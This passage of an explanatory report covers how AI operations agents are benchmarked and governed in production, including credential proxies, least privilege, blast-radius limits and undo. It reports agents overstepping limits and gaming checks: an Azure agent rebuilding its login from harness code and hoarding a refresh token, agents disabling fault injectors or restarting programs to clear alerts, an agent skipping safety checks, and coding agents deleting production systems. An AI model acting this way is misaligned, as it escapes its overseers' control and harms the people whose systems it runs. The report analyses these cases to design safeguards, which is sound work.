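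Newer models have solved a smaller version, SREGym-Lite, which has 17 faults. Rachleff and colleagues collected the best end-to-end score published for each model as of October 15, 2026:

| Model | Agent | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall and CloudThinker | 100% |
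| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |

The rise from 45.1% to 100% took only a few months. The harness changed along with the model, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Cognition ran the Devin Oncall tests itself, but CloudThinker, another company's agent, also has a perfect score on the public leaderboard. Rachleff and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that on-call work is solved. They say that agents still stop at the first plausible cause in production, where they face old systems and huge volumes of telemetry.

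### What 17 out of 17 proves

A perfect score on 17 faults is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If an agent fails in a share f of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that such a run leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent that fails about 16% of the time would still succeed on all 17 attempts 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 straight successes, or 473 attempts if one of them fails.

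The number of successes the shop needs depends on the action. With a 20-minute wait for an engineer, the earlier example gave a threshold for p of 0.20 for a rollback and about 0.996 for rebuilding the environment. By this formula, two straight successes are enough for the rollback, while the rebuild needs 751. Two is far too few in practice, because the formula assumes that the test cases are independent and representative of the shop's incidents.

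Repeated attempts at one fault are not independent cases. The 45.1% score equals 23 successes in 51 attempts, which suggests three attempts at each of the 17 faults. Even twenty attempts at each would test the agent on only 17 faults, but repetition does help measure consistency. In Bi and colleagues' tests, Codex with the weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same 90 cases, while with GPT-6.1 Sol it stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%.

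Small test sets also produce odd results. On the 13 new kinds of problem in SREGym, Claude Code succeeded in 28.2% of attempts without added disturbances and 48.7% with them. Disturbances shouldn't help, so much of that gap is probably due to chance.

The test cases also have to resemble the organization's own incidents. Suppose cache failures cause 10% of those incidents, and the agent misreads every one as a shortage of capacity. If 17 incidents are picked at random, there is a 17% chance that none is a cache failure, and the agent could then get a perfect score. If the test set has no cache failures, even 299 successes won't reveal the problem.

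### How injected faults differ from real ones

An injected fault usually begins at a known moment, in one place, in a previously healthy system. Zhao and colleagues point out that real faults may develop gradually, overlap, or come from a policy or an outside supplier. Models may also have learned to recognize a benchmark's conventions.

Careful test design can widen this gap. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 69 because the period before the fault wasn't clean and 56 because the telemetry held no evidence of the fault. Excluding these cases makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the shop's agent will meet both kinds of incident. When the evidence is missing, the agent should escalate, and Zhao and colleagues recommend that benchmarks count escalation in such cases as correct.

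Some benchmarks are too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that simple rules matched or beat leading root-cause analysis (RCA) methods on four common benchmarks. The paper then presents a harder one, built by injecting 9,152 faults and keeping only the 1,430 cases that passed a set of checks, including one for a noticeable effect on users.

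Agents can also exploit the test. Clark and colleagues note that in two earlier benchmarks, the fault injector ran as a visible program that an agent could find and disable. In one of these, ITBench, repeatedly restarting programs cleared the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the fault. Clark and colleagues hide their injector from the agent and check the state of the system instead of the alert. The shop should likewise check in its own tests whether customers can pay.

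### From recordings to live action

Zhao and colleagues arrange tests in five settings, each more realistic and riskier than the last. The shop could use them as follows.

| Setting | In the shop | What success supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static data | Public recordings of failures | Comparing agents on diagnosis | Performance on the shop's own incidents |
| Replay | Records of the shop's past incidents | Diagnosis of kinds of incident the shop has had | Whether a proposed repair would work |
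| Sandbox | Faults injected into a copy of the shop | Using repair tools and reversing a bad change | Behaviour with real customers and data |
| Shadow mode | Live alerts, with write actions blocked | Diagnosis and choice of action in current conditions | What the blocked actions would have done |
| Limited live action | Rollback on a small part of the service | That action, within those limits | Other actions and rare failures |

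An agent's maker can fairly claim only what the highest setting tested supports. Zhao and colleagues also grade published evidence on a scale from E0 to E4. E0 is an untested idea, E1 is a benchmark, E2 is a test on replayed production incidents, E3 is a deployment or user study, and E4 is a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm. E3 evidence shows that people use a system, but not that it improves outcomes. The grade applies only to the part tested, so a log collector's year of working in production isn't evidence for the model's diagnoses.

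Replay works only if the shop cuts off each record at the moment of the alert, because a later comment such as "rolled back, payments recovered" gives away the answer. Clark and colleagues object to recordings more generally, because an agent working from one can't try something and watch how the system responds, which is a large part of real troubleshooting.

Shadow mode removes the problem of hindsight. The harness runs the agent's read requests as usual but records its write requests without executing them. A reviewer later compares each proposal with what the responding engineers did. If the agent and the engineers both chose a rollback and the service recovered, the proposal was probably right. If the agent proposed a restart and the engineers rolled back, the comparison doesn't show whether the restart would have worked.

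Shadow mode is also slow. With five bad releases a month, the shop would need about five years to collect 299 of them, and it would surely replace the model and much of the checkout service in that time. The shop can add cases from replay and the sandbox, but it can't treat them as equivalent to live incidents. The slow pace is a good reason to start with actions whose mistakes do little harm, since they need less evidence.

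### Google's nightly tests

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of reference answer. Bronze answers come from automatic labelling rules. Software also produces silver answers, but Google calibrates them against experts' answers and requires a minimum quality. Experts verify gold answers.

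Experts can't check everything, so Google gives them a sample drawn from different kinds of incidents and uses their answers to correct the rest. Suppose bronze labels mark 950 of 1,000 proposed repairs as right. Experts check a sample and find that 4% of the repairs marked right were wrong, and 20% of those marked wrong were right. The corrected number of right repairs is 912 + 10 = 922, so the agent's true precision is about 92.2% rather than 95%. If an action requires 94% precision, the agent would pass on the bronze labels alone but fail after the correction.

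Google grades the agent's reasoning and its final repair separately. To grade the reasoning, it reconstructs what human responders did from their chat messages, notes and commands, and a language model compares the agent's steps with theirs. Ordinary software grades the repair, which must match the reference exactly, including the program and version, so an answer of just "roll back" gets no credit.

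Exact matching suits an agent that acts alone, because nobody is there to fill in a missing version number. But it can reject a good repair if the engineer chose a different one. Clark and colleagues did not grade diagnoses against exact labels because correct answers often failed to match them.

Google collects gold answers during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a list of the repairs applied, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects it. This saves a lot of labelling, but engineers may accept wrong suggestions as readily as people approve unsafe permission requests. Those errors would enter the data Google uses to correct everything else. Having a second expert label some incidents without seeing the suggestions would show how often engineers accept wrong ones.

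### Results from the field

Google's best-supported field result is for a tool that suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer, along with ways to check it. In an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the tool, it reduced the mean time to mitigation by 10%. People still chose every repair, so the test doesn't show that an agent can safely act alone.

Google also reports a reduction of roughly 44% for its investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence for each incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe how they measured this, and the figure covers only "supported incidents", which may be familiar problems that engineers would have solved quickly anyway. The two percentages therefore don't show that the dashboards help four times as much as the suggested causes.

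*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week study of an agent at Amazon with a team of eight engineers. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to search runbooks and logs, and posted its first comment on a ticket after a median of 36 seconds. Engineers made all the repairs. The study covered 232 tickets, which the paper also calls incidents, although one incident could open several tickets. The study had no control group, and the paper gives no figures from before the agent was introduced.

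Resolution times did not improve from the first phase to the second, although D’Antonio and Xie describe a downward trend. Dividing the total days open by the number of alarm tickets gives 4.2 days per ticket in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The weekly average for automatic alarms fell from 12.9 days in week 3 of the first phase to 0.7 in week 8, but it was back up to 8.8 days in week 7 of the second phase. Resolution time also depends on many things besides the agent, and D’Antonio and Xie write that they would have liked to measure time to diagnosis.

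Human ratings are easier to collect than either measure. In a 2025 Amazon talk, *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Theofilos Papapanagiotou set targets of a first hypothesis within 30 seconds and a helpful rating at least 70% of the time. The 70% target may be fine for an assistant, since an engineer can ignore the other 30%, but an unattended agent would act on its bad hypotheses too.

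Success rates can also leave out the incidents that an agent avoids. Suppose the shop has 100 incidents that its agent is permitted to handle. The agent attempts the 20 easiest, repairs 19 of them and escalates the other 80. Its success rate is 95%, but it has repaired only 19% of the incidents. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both attempted and eligible cases. The 95% rate isn't an estimate of how the agent would do on the 80 it escalated, though a cautious agent may be what the shop wants.

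### Promoting one action at a time

The shop should promote each action separately, because evidence about one may not apply to another. An agent can be excellent at recognizing bad releases and still add servers whenever the cache fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Rolling back a checkout release fits these criteria well.

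The tests for rollback should include incidents where rolling back is the wrong choice, such as a cache failure, a surge of customers, or a release that changed how the shop stores orders. Otherwise, an agent that always rolls back could get a perfect score. If the agent does well on replays and in shadow mode, the shop can let it roll back one server, then the whole service. The team would check the outcome of each repair and record which incidents the agent escalated.

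The agent can't qualify this way to rebuild the environment unattended. The shop will never have 751 real rebuilds to count, and rebuilding a copy many times wouldn't show that the agent knows when to rebuild the original. People should still make that decision, even if the agent has a perfect record on rollbacks.

Zhao and colleagues would revoke a permission after a material change to the agent's tools or the conditions in which it works, as well as after a change in telemetry. The agent also needs new tests after a model update. Zhao and colleagues recommend watching for changes in how often the agent escalates, people overrule it or someone has to reverse its repairs.

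The shop can also set a numerical trigger in advance. Suppose it estimates from its tests that 5% of the agent's rollbacks will be mistakes. If that rate still holds, three or more of the next ten rollbacks would be mistakes only about 1% of the time, so the shop could suspend the permission at the third mistake. If the rate had risen to 50%, the agent would make a third mistake within ten rollbacks about 95% of the time. At five rollbacks a month, though, ten would take two months, so the shop also needs a stricter rule for serious harm. One rollback that loses customers' orders should be enough to send the agent back to shadow mode.

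## Authorisation: identity, permissions and credentials

The shop can decide that its agent may roll back the checkout service and do nothing else. But that decision has no effect if the agent uses the login of an engineer who can also delete the database, because the database checks only the login's permissions. The shop needs its production systems to refuse any action the agent isn't supposed to take.

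A prototype usually serves only the developer whose login it uses. In production, the same agent may answer questions from support staff, engineers and administrators, and investigate automated alerts. No one person's permissions suit all of that work. If the agent still uses the developer's login, it may lose access it needs or gain access it should not have when the developer changes teams. The logs will also record the agent's changes to production as the developer's.

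Logins also expire, and renewing one often takes a person. In an early test at Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent was preparing a code change when its GitHub token (a string that a program presents in place of a password) expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, rebuilt the login procedure from it, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new token to disk, along with a refresh token, which its holder can use to get more tokens. Nobody had attacked the system. The harness was supposed to control the agent's credentials, but the agent could read the harness's code on disk.

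### An identity and permissions for the agent

Google's rules bar agents from running on developers' credentials. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require each agent to have a strongly authenticated identity, distinct from any human user's, and to receive access only on demand. One common way to provide this identity is for the platform that starts the agent to give it a signed document that soon expires. Other services check the signature, so there is no password for anyone to copy. Because the identity is the agent's alone, an engineer who distrusts the agent can disable it without locking out a colleague.

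An identity establishes only which program is making a request. The usual principle for deciding what the program may do is least privilege, which means giving it only the permissions its work requires. An administrator can list these permissions in advance for a program that does the same job every night, but an operations agent chooses its own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves open how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

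Write permissions are easier to narrow than read permissions. An investigation can lead almost anywhere, so the shop might let its agent read most telemetry, except where it contains customers' personal data. But the useful repairs are few and known beforehand, so the shop can permit a specific operation on a specific target, such as rolling back the checkout service but not the database behind it.

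A permission can also have a time limit. Microsoft issues authority for one task, and it expires when the task ends. Suppose the shop has five bad releases a month and grants a ten-minute rollback permission for each. The agent then has write access for 50 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 0.1% of the time. If it misreads a graph at any other time, it can't act on the mistake. This protection is lost if the agent can get a permission just by asking, so before granting one, software outside the agent has to confirm that checkout has an open incident and that a release came shortly before it.

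### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a change must not approve it. With an agent, a team can easily follow this rule formally without getting an independent review. An engineer tells the agent to make a change, the agent proposes it under its own identity, and the same engineer approves it. The record shows two identities, but only one person has considered the change. To prevent this, the approval system has to treat the agent and whoever instructed it as one party.

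When an agent runs unattended, ordinary software checks conditions that people set in advance, in place of a human approver. The agent must not be able to edit those conditions or interfere with the software. Microsoft's first design kept the harness, the agent's own code and the credentials on one machine. A rule on that machine could check the agent's commands before they ran, but the agent could read the rule, change it or shut it down. Microsoft has since moved the harness and the credentials out of the environment where the agent runs code.

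Guarding individual tools isn't enough either. Microsoft recently closed a gap in which an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another route. The shop would have the same gap if it removed "delete environment" from the agent's tools but left the agent a general command line with deletion rights. If the agent's identity has no deletion rights, the server refuses a deletion request whichever tool sends it.

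### How a credential exchange works

Even a narrow credential is dangerous if the agent can read it, because the agent may save it, repeat it in a report or use it for something else. Microsoft's rule is that the environment where the agent's tools run may use credentials but never possess them. Suppose the shop's agent rolls back a release by changing a file on GitHub that sets which version of checkout runs. The exchange would go as follows.

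1. The agent runs the ordinary `git push` command inside its isolated environment.
2. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a placeholder that is worthless to GitHub.
3. Git sends its request with the handle attached. The request has to pass through a proxy, which runs outside the agent's environment.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call and that nobody has used it before. It also checks that the request is going to the checkout repository and does only what the shop approved, which is to push to one branch.
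5. If every check passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.
6. GitHub makes the change. The handle no longer works, and the credential has never entered the agent's environment.

The check on the destination has to be this specific because a stolen credential is often most useful at sites the agent legitimately visits. The shop can't block GitHub, because the agent needs it, but the shop can configure the proxy to add a credential only to requests for the task's repository.

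This design also solves the expired token problem in Microsoft's early test. The proxy renews the token, so the agent has no login procedure to rebuild and no access to a refresh token. However, the proxy can't check whether the rollback is a good idea. If the agent has misdiagnosed a cache failure, the proxy will still add the credential to a mistaken but permitted request.

The proxy also becomes an attractive target, especially if it stores long-lived keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the hosting company Railway in October 2026. The attacker obtained and decrypted variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) belonging to up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit. A credential valid for ten minutes and stolen at the start would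 have expired long before then, while a permanent key works until its owner replaces it. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who stays inside and keeps collecting new credentials, but they limit what the attacker can use after being expelled.

### The confused deputy

A support worker at the shop can view dashboards but can't roll back releases. The worker asks the agent to put checkout back to yesterday's version, and the agent, which has permission, does so. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them. Every permission check passes because it uses only the agent's identity, not the worker's.

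Microsoft's remedy is that the agent's environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it. In set notation, where ∩ means "what these have in common":

allowed actions = caller's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The agent may take an action only if both it and the person making the request have permission. A support worker who lacks permission to roll back can't do so through the agent, however convincing the request is. Likewise, an administrator who may delete the database by hand can't do it through an agent that lacks that permission.

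Microsoft applies the rule before the model starts to reason. Under its access roles, readers can watch the agent but not direct it, and users can chat with it but not change how it behaves for others. Operators can manage the shared configuration, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate that power. The caller's role determines which tools the harness offers and which credentials the proxy will add. If the harness only stated the role in a prompt, enforcement would depend on the model following the instruction.

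A caller can also use someone else's authority indirectly. Someone with few permissions might leave a note in the agent's memory that influences an administrator's session a week later, so a caller's role must also determine whether they can write to memory.

When an alert starts the session, there is no human caller, so the shop has to give the alert its own permissions. A checkout alert, for example, might authorize a checkout rollback and nothing else. But if the support worker can edit the alert's threshold, they can get a rollback by setting off the alert. Permission to edit an alert should therefore be at least as hard to get as permission for the actions the alert authorizes.

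The rule will sometimes slow a repair. If the support worker notices the fault before any alert fires, the agent has to page an engineer even when a rollback is clearly right. The shop can make these delays less common by improving its alerts, which is safer than letting the agent make exceptions.

### Certificate-bound admission

The credential proxy checks where a request is going and what it does, but not the reasons for it. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu (2026) propose a system that also checks the evidence for the request. It is a research design with a prototype, and they have not tested it in production.

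The agent in this design has no credentials for making changes. It submits a proposal, which software turns into a contract with fixed fields for the target, the conditions before and after the change, and the way to undo it. Other software gathers the evidence and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the evidence. The system then scores the possible consequences:

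R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, P is any extra privilege required, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the action is to reverse, and U is the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers set by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with experts' judgements.

The score and the organization's policy determine how much checking the proposal needs. Restarting a program that stores no data needs only a policy check. A rollback also needs approval from several automated validators, and a firewall change needs human signatures as well. The system never lets an agent delete audit logs. Fixed prohibitions like this are needed because a weighted sum can underrate an action that is very harmful in one respect. For example, deleting the shop's order database might affect a single resource, require no new privilege and be supported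 by strong evidence, yet be impossible to undo.

If the proposal passes, the system signs a certificate that covers this contract and this evidence for a limited time. A separate program called a broker makes the change using its own credentials. Just before acting, the broker checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked, and that the target system hasn't changed since approval. If an engineer has rolled back checkout in the meantime, the last check should stop the agent's rollback.

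A policy that required evidence from all five safety checks could have stopped the shutdown in which Microsoft's agent skipped two of them. The system would not have issued a certificate, and the agent's memory of a similar case would not have counted as evidence.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 500 contracts labelled by three experts, running the full set five times for 2,500 attempts. The median time was 1.84 milliseconds for a policy check and 185 milliseconds for a check by validators, both negligible in an outage. The system admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%. The tests ran on one workstation with simulated targets, and each run used the same contracts, so the results provide less evidence about rare mistakes than 2,500 attempts might suggest.

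A certificate also can't correct false or misleading evidence, so the system might still approve extra servers for a failing cache. The guarantee holds only if the infrastructure accepts changes from the broker alone. One forgotten administrator key would give the agent a way around the broker.

### The state of the standards

The shop can use existing standards for most of these mechanisms. OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a user authorize a program to act on another service without giving the program a password. The program gets a token that permits a defined set of actions, called its scope. A 2020 extension, token exchange, lets a token identify both a user and the program acting for that user, which helps a service apply the confused-deputy rule. Proposals to adapt OAuth further for agents are still IETF drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it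 lapses after six months unless someone renews it, so a team that builds on one should expect changes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth. A tool server must accept only tokens issued for that server, which makes it harder to reuse a token elsewhere. According to Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, the specification also warns against collecting secrets through the protocol's mechanism for asking users questions. But a valid token doesn't guarantee that the tool behind it stays the same. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after a team had approved it, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. A team can guard against this by recording the approved operations and blocking the server if they change.

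In an August 2026 blog post, NIST said that organizations can already issue tightly scoped tokens that work only with their intended service, although the standards still need to evolve for agents. It also warned that moving to a modern protocol doesn't by itself solve the old problem of overly broad access. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

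NIST's work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper received over 600 formal responses. As of November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to help decide whether to build a demonstration.

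WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. The shop's agent might ask a payment company's agent to retry failed charges, and that agent might call a bank's. Each company would need to verify who authorised the request and what limits earlier steps placed on it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the infrastructure for such fine-grained control is still maturing. Large organisations can have this problem internally. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes an intelligence official as saying that the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across agencies. A shop that runs one agent within its own systems can avoid most of these difficulties.

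### The AWS outage of December 2025

The two best-known permission failures involved coding agents working for engineers, not operations agents responding to alerts, but permissions work the same way in both cases.

In the first, Amazon's Kiro tool reportedly deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, and The Stack quotes its explanation that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". (A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) Amazon says the interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer and that no customers contacted it about the problem. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times account, in which Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as human operators and no second person had to review their changes.

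Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Asking the engineer to approve an action does not narrow the role's permissions. Amazon argued that any tool could have caused the same trouble. That is true of any tool using the engineer's role, which is a good reason to give the agent a narrower one. An agent without deletion rights could not have deleted the environment, even if the engineer's role allowed it.

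Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, among other safeguards. This is separation of duties, though The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A senior employee told the Financial Times that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is false.

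Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute a few months later. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far (Fortune, 2026). Sign-off by senior engineers may catch some bad changes, but people approve dangerous requests so often that narrower permissions would probably help more.

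### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, in nine seconds. Its founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

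Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it could also delete production data. Of the agent's written rules, the one that Crane quotes prohibits destructive git commands, but the deletion was a direct request to Railway. Even a better-worded rule would have worked only if the model followed it. If the token had permitted only domain changes, Railway would have refused the deletion.

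Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But Crane probably needed to manage domains in production, and a production token might still have allowed the deletion.

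Brokered credentials would have addressed this more directly. With a proxy like Microsoft's, the agent would have found no reusable token, and a handle issued for a domain change would not have authorised a deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. These are improvements, but offering a fixed set of tools doesn't ensure that an agent can't go rogue, contrary to Abdelwahab's claim. In the PocketOS incident, the agent bypassed the safer tools and called Railway directly with a token it had found.

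An operations agent is especially likely to find stray tokens because much of its job is reading configuration files and logs. Even if the shop gives its agent a carefully limited identity, the agent might come across an engineer's old administrator key during an investigation. Before the first unattended night, the shop should search everything the agent can read for working keys and revoke them.

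## Limiting and undoing the agent's actions

An agent with narrow permissions can still use a permitted action at the wrong time or on too much of the system. If the shop lets its agent restart the checkout service, every permission check will pass even if the agent restarts every copy at once and takes checkout down. The shop needs to limit the damage a mistaken repair can do and, where possible, undo the repair.

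### One request through Google's gateway

Google's agents send each repair request to a gateway named Actus, which checks the request and makes the change itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe its steps. Suppose the shop builds a similar gateway, and at 02:40 its agent decides that the copies of its checkout service are running out of memory and need a restart.

The agent has to choose from a catalogue of repairs, which the gateway filters for each request. It can pick "restart copies of a service", but it can't write its own script. The gateway then fills in the details to produce a plan that software can check.

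*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a research design for repairing online services, limits the agent to a catalogue of seven kinds of action. A small program checks each proposal's scope and looks for conflicts with other repairs. If it rejects a proposal, it returns the broken rule to the agent, which gets up to three attempts. A short catalogue can exclude deletion, but it can't stop an agent from submitting a well-formed request to restart the wrong service.

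The next step is a dry run, in which the production system works out what a command would change without changing anything. Google requires every system its agents use to support dry runs. A dry run would show that a restart was about to affect 200 copies instead of 20, but not whether the copies still running could handle the customers.

The gateway also checks that the request belongs to an open incident, so the agent can't start repairing a service that has no reported fault. It then checks for other actions in progress. If an engineer is already rolling back checkout, a restart could interfere with the rollback, and nobody would know which action had helped.

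If a request's risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway downgrades the request from L3 to L2 on Google's scale and asks an engineer to approve it, even if the agent normally has permission to act alone. This lets the gateway respond to conditions that the team couldn't have known about when it set the agent's authority level.

If the request passes, the gateway makes the change and keeps querying the infrastructure until it can determine whether the repair worked. Engineers can also use an emergency stop, which Google calls the "Red Button", to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or make every agent wait for approval.

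Pausing an action doesn't reverse it. If an engineer stops a rollback halfway, checkout will run two versions side by side until someone finishes or reverses the rollback. An emergency stop also needs a person to press it, so an unattended agent has to rely mainly on automatic limits.

Google puts some of these limits in the repair tools, which must be unable to take down production on their own, whether an agent or a person calls them. For example, the tool that moves traffic away from a group of servers checks for spare capacity and applies a global rate limit. These limits give some protection if the gateway wrongly allows a request. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often the gateway blocks or downgrades requests, so it is hard to tell how much harm the gateway prevents.

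### How many copies can restart at once

The shop can set a blast-radius limit for restarts by working out its spare capacity. Suppose checkout has 20 copies, of which 2 are already unhealthy, and the current load needs 14:

20 − 2 − 14 = 4

The agent may therefore restart at most four healthy copies at once. The two unhealthy copies aren't serving customers, so restarting them doesn't count toward this limit.

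A fixed percentage would be simpler but less safe. A 25% limit would let the agent restart five copies, leaving 13 to handle traffic that needs 14. Each would receive about 8% more traffic than it could handle. If one of them then failed, the other 12 would be about 17% over capacity, and more would probably fail.

The gateway should recalculate the allowance before each batch. If the first four copies restart properly, the agent can restart the next four. If they fail to restart, only 14 healthy copies remain, so the allowance drops to zero and the agent has to stop. Checkout is still running, but the failed restart has used up the shop's spare capacity.

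The allowance also changes with traffic. When heavy traffic requires 17 copies, the agent could restart only one. Using the full allowance leaves no room for an unrelated failure during the restart, so the shop might choose a limit of two or three when the calculation gives four.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar check for agents that repair network devices at Microsoft. Before each repair, the system works out which services and customers a mistake would affect, whether other devices could take over, and whether work already in progress would add to the harm. If the predicted impact is too large, the system blocks the repair and escalates the incident.

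### How repeated repairs spread an outage

Several small repairs can do more damage than a single large one. Suppose checkout is slow because its database is overloaded. Restarting a copy of checkout empties its cache, so the copy sends more queries to the database. Checkout gets slower, more alerts fire, and the agent responds with more restarts. Even if the agent never restarts more than four copies at once, it keeps the database overloaded.

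A rate limit caps the number of actions in a period, such as eight restarts an hour. A circuit breaker blocks further actions after too many failures. In the shop, it might block restarts after two batches in a row fail to improve checkout. The rate limit works even if the shop can't tell whether the repairs are helping, but the circuit breaker can stop the agent sooner when they clearly aren't.

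Software outside the agent sessions has to keep both counts. Otherwise, if one fault sets off five alerts and each alert starts its own session that allows four restarts, the sessions could together restart all 20 copies.

Google requires rate limits and automatic circuit breakers specifically for agents. Malik describes two kinds of circuit breaker. One reduces the agent's authority over a single category of incident when it fails too often in that category. In the shop, this would stop the agent from responding to cache failures while still letting it roll back bad releases. The other can limit the entire system to giving advice when failures rise across all categories. That would help if a bad model update or broken telemetry had made the agent worse at everything.

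Automation without a language model can also make repeated mistakes. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in Narya, Microsoft's older system for preventing interruptions to virtual machines. Some of Narya's rules became outdated and wrongly marked many host machines as likely to fail within a short time. Narya may stop placing new virtual machines on a host it has marked, so enough false predictions could use up the spare capacity. Microsoft limits how often Narya can act and uses separate software to detect sudden changes in its predictions, so that engineers can pause a bad rule.

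### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

Once the agent notices that a repair has failed, it can try to put the system back as it was. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal rule called transactional no-regression. The agent groups its commands into a transaction, which it either keeps or reverses as a whole.

The rule needs a number for how bad the system's condition is. STRATUS defines the severity μ of a state s as:

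μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, and L is the number of unhealthy servers. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. A complete crash has infinite severity.

Before a transaction, the agent records the system's state. It then runs its commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes only if the system hasn't crashed and:

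μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

Otherwise it restores the earlier state. If the severity was b when the agent detected the fault, the rule guarantees that μ(s) ≤ b whenever no transaction is in progress.

The proof is by induction. Severity starts at b. A transaction that the agent keeps can't raise it, and reversing a transaction returns the system to a state whose severity was at most b. Reading telemetry doesn't change the system. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS also caps each transaction at 20 commands, which limits how long the system can stay in an unfinished state.

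Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a faulty software upgrade that raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, after which the agent returns it to 15. A successful upgrade also raises severity at first, from 15 to 22, before lowering it to 11. Waiting until the end of the transaction lets the agent complete the successful upgrade. The guarantee doesn't cover severity during a transaction, so customers still experience the increases to 22 and 30.

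The proof also doesn't account for changes the agent didn't cause. If traffic rises during a good repair, severity may go up and the agent will undo the repair, while a fall in traffic may lead it to keep a harmful change. Severity also includes only what the system measures, so a repair that clears two alerts but silently loses orders would count as an improvement.

### How undo works, and how much it helped

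STRATUS saves each resource's state on a stack before changing the resource. To undo a transaction, ordinary software uses the stack to reverse the changes, starting with the latest. This suits Kubernetes well because engineers describe the setup they want and Kubernetes adjusts the running system to match, so restoring the old description brings back most of the old setup.

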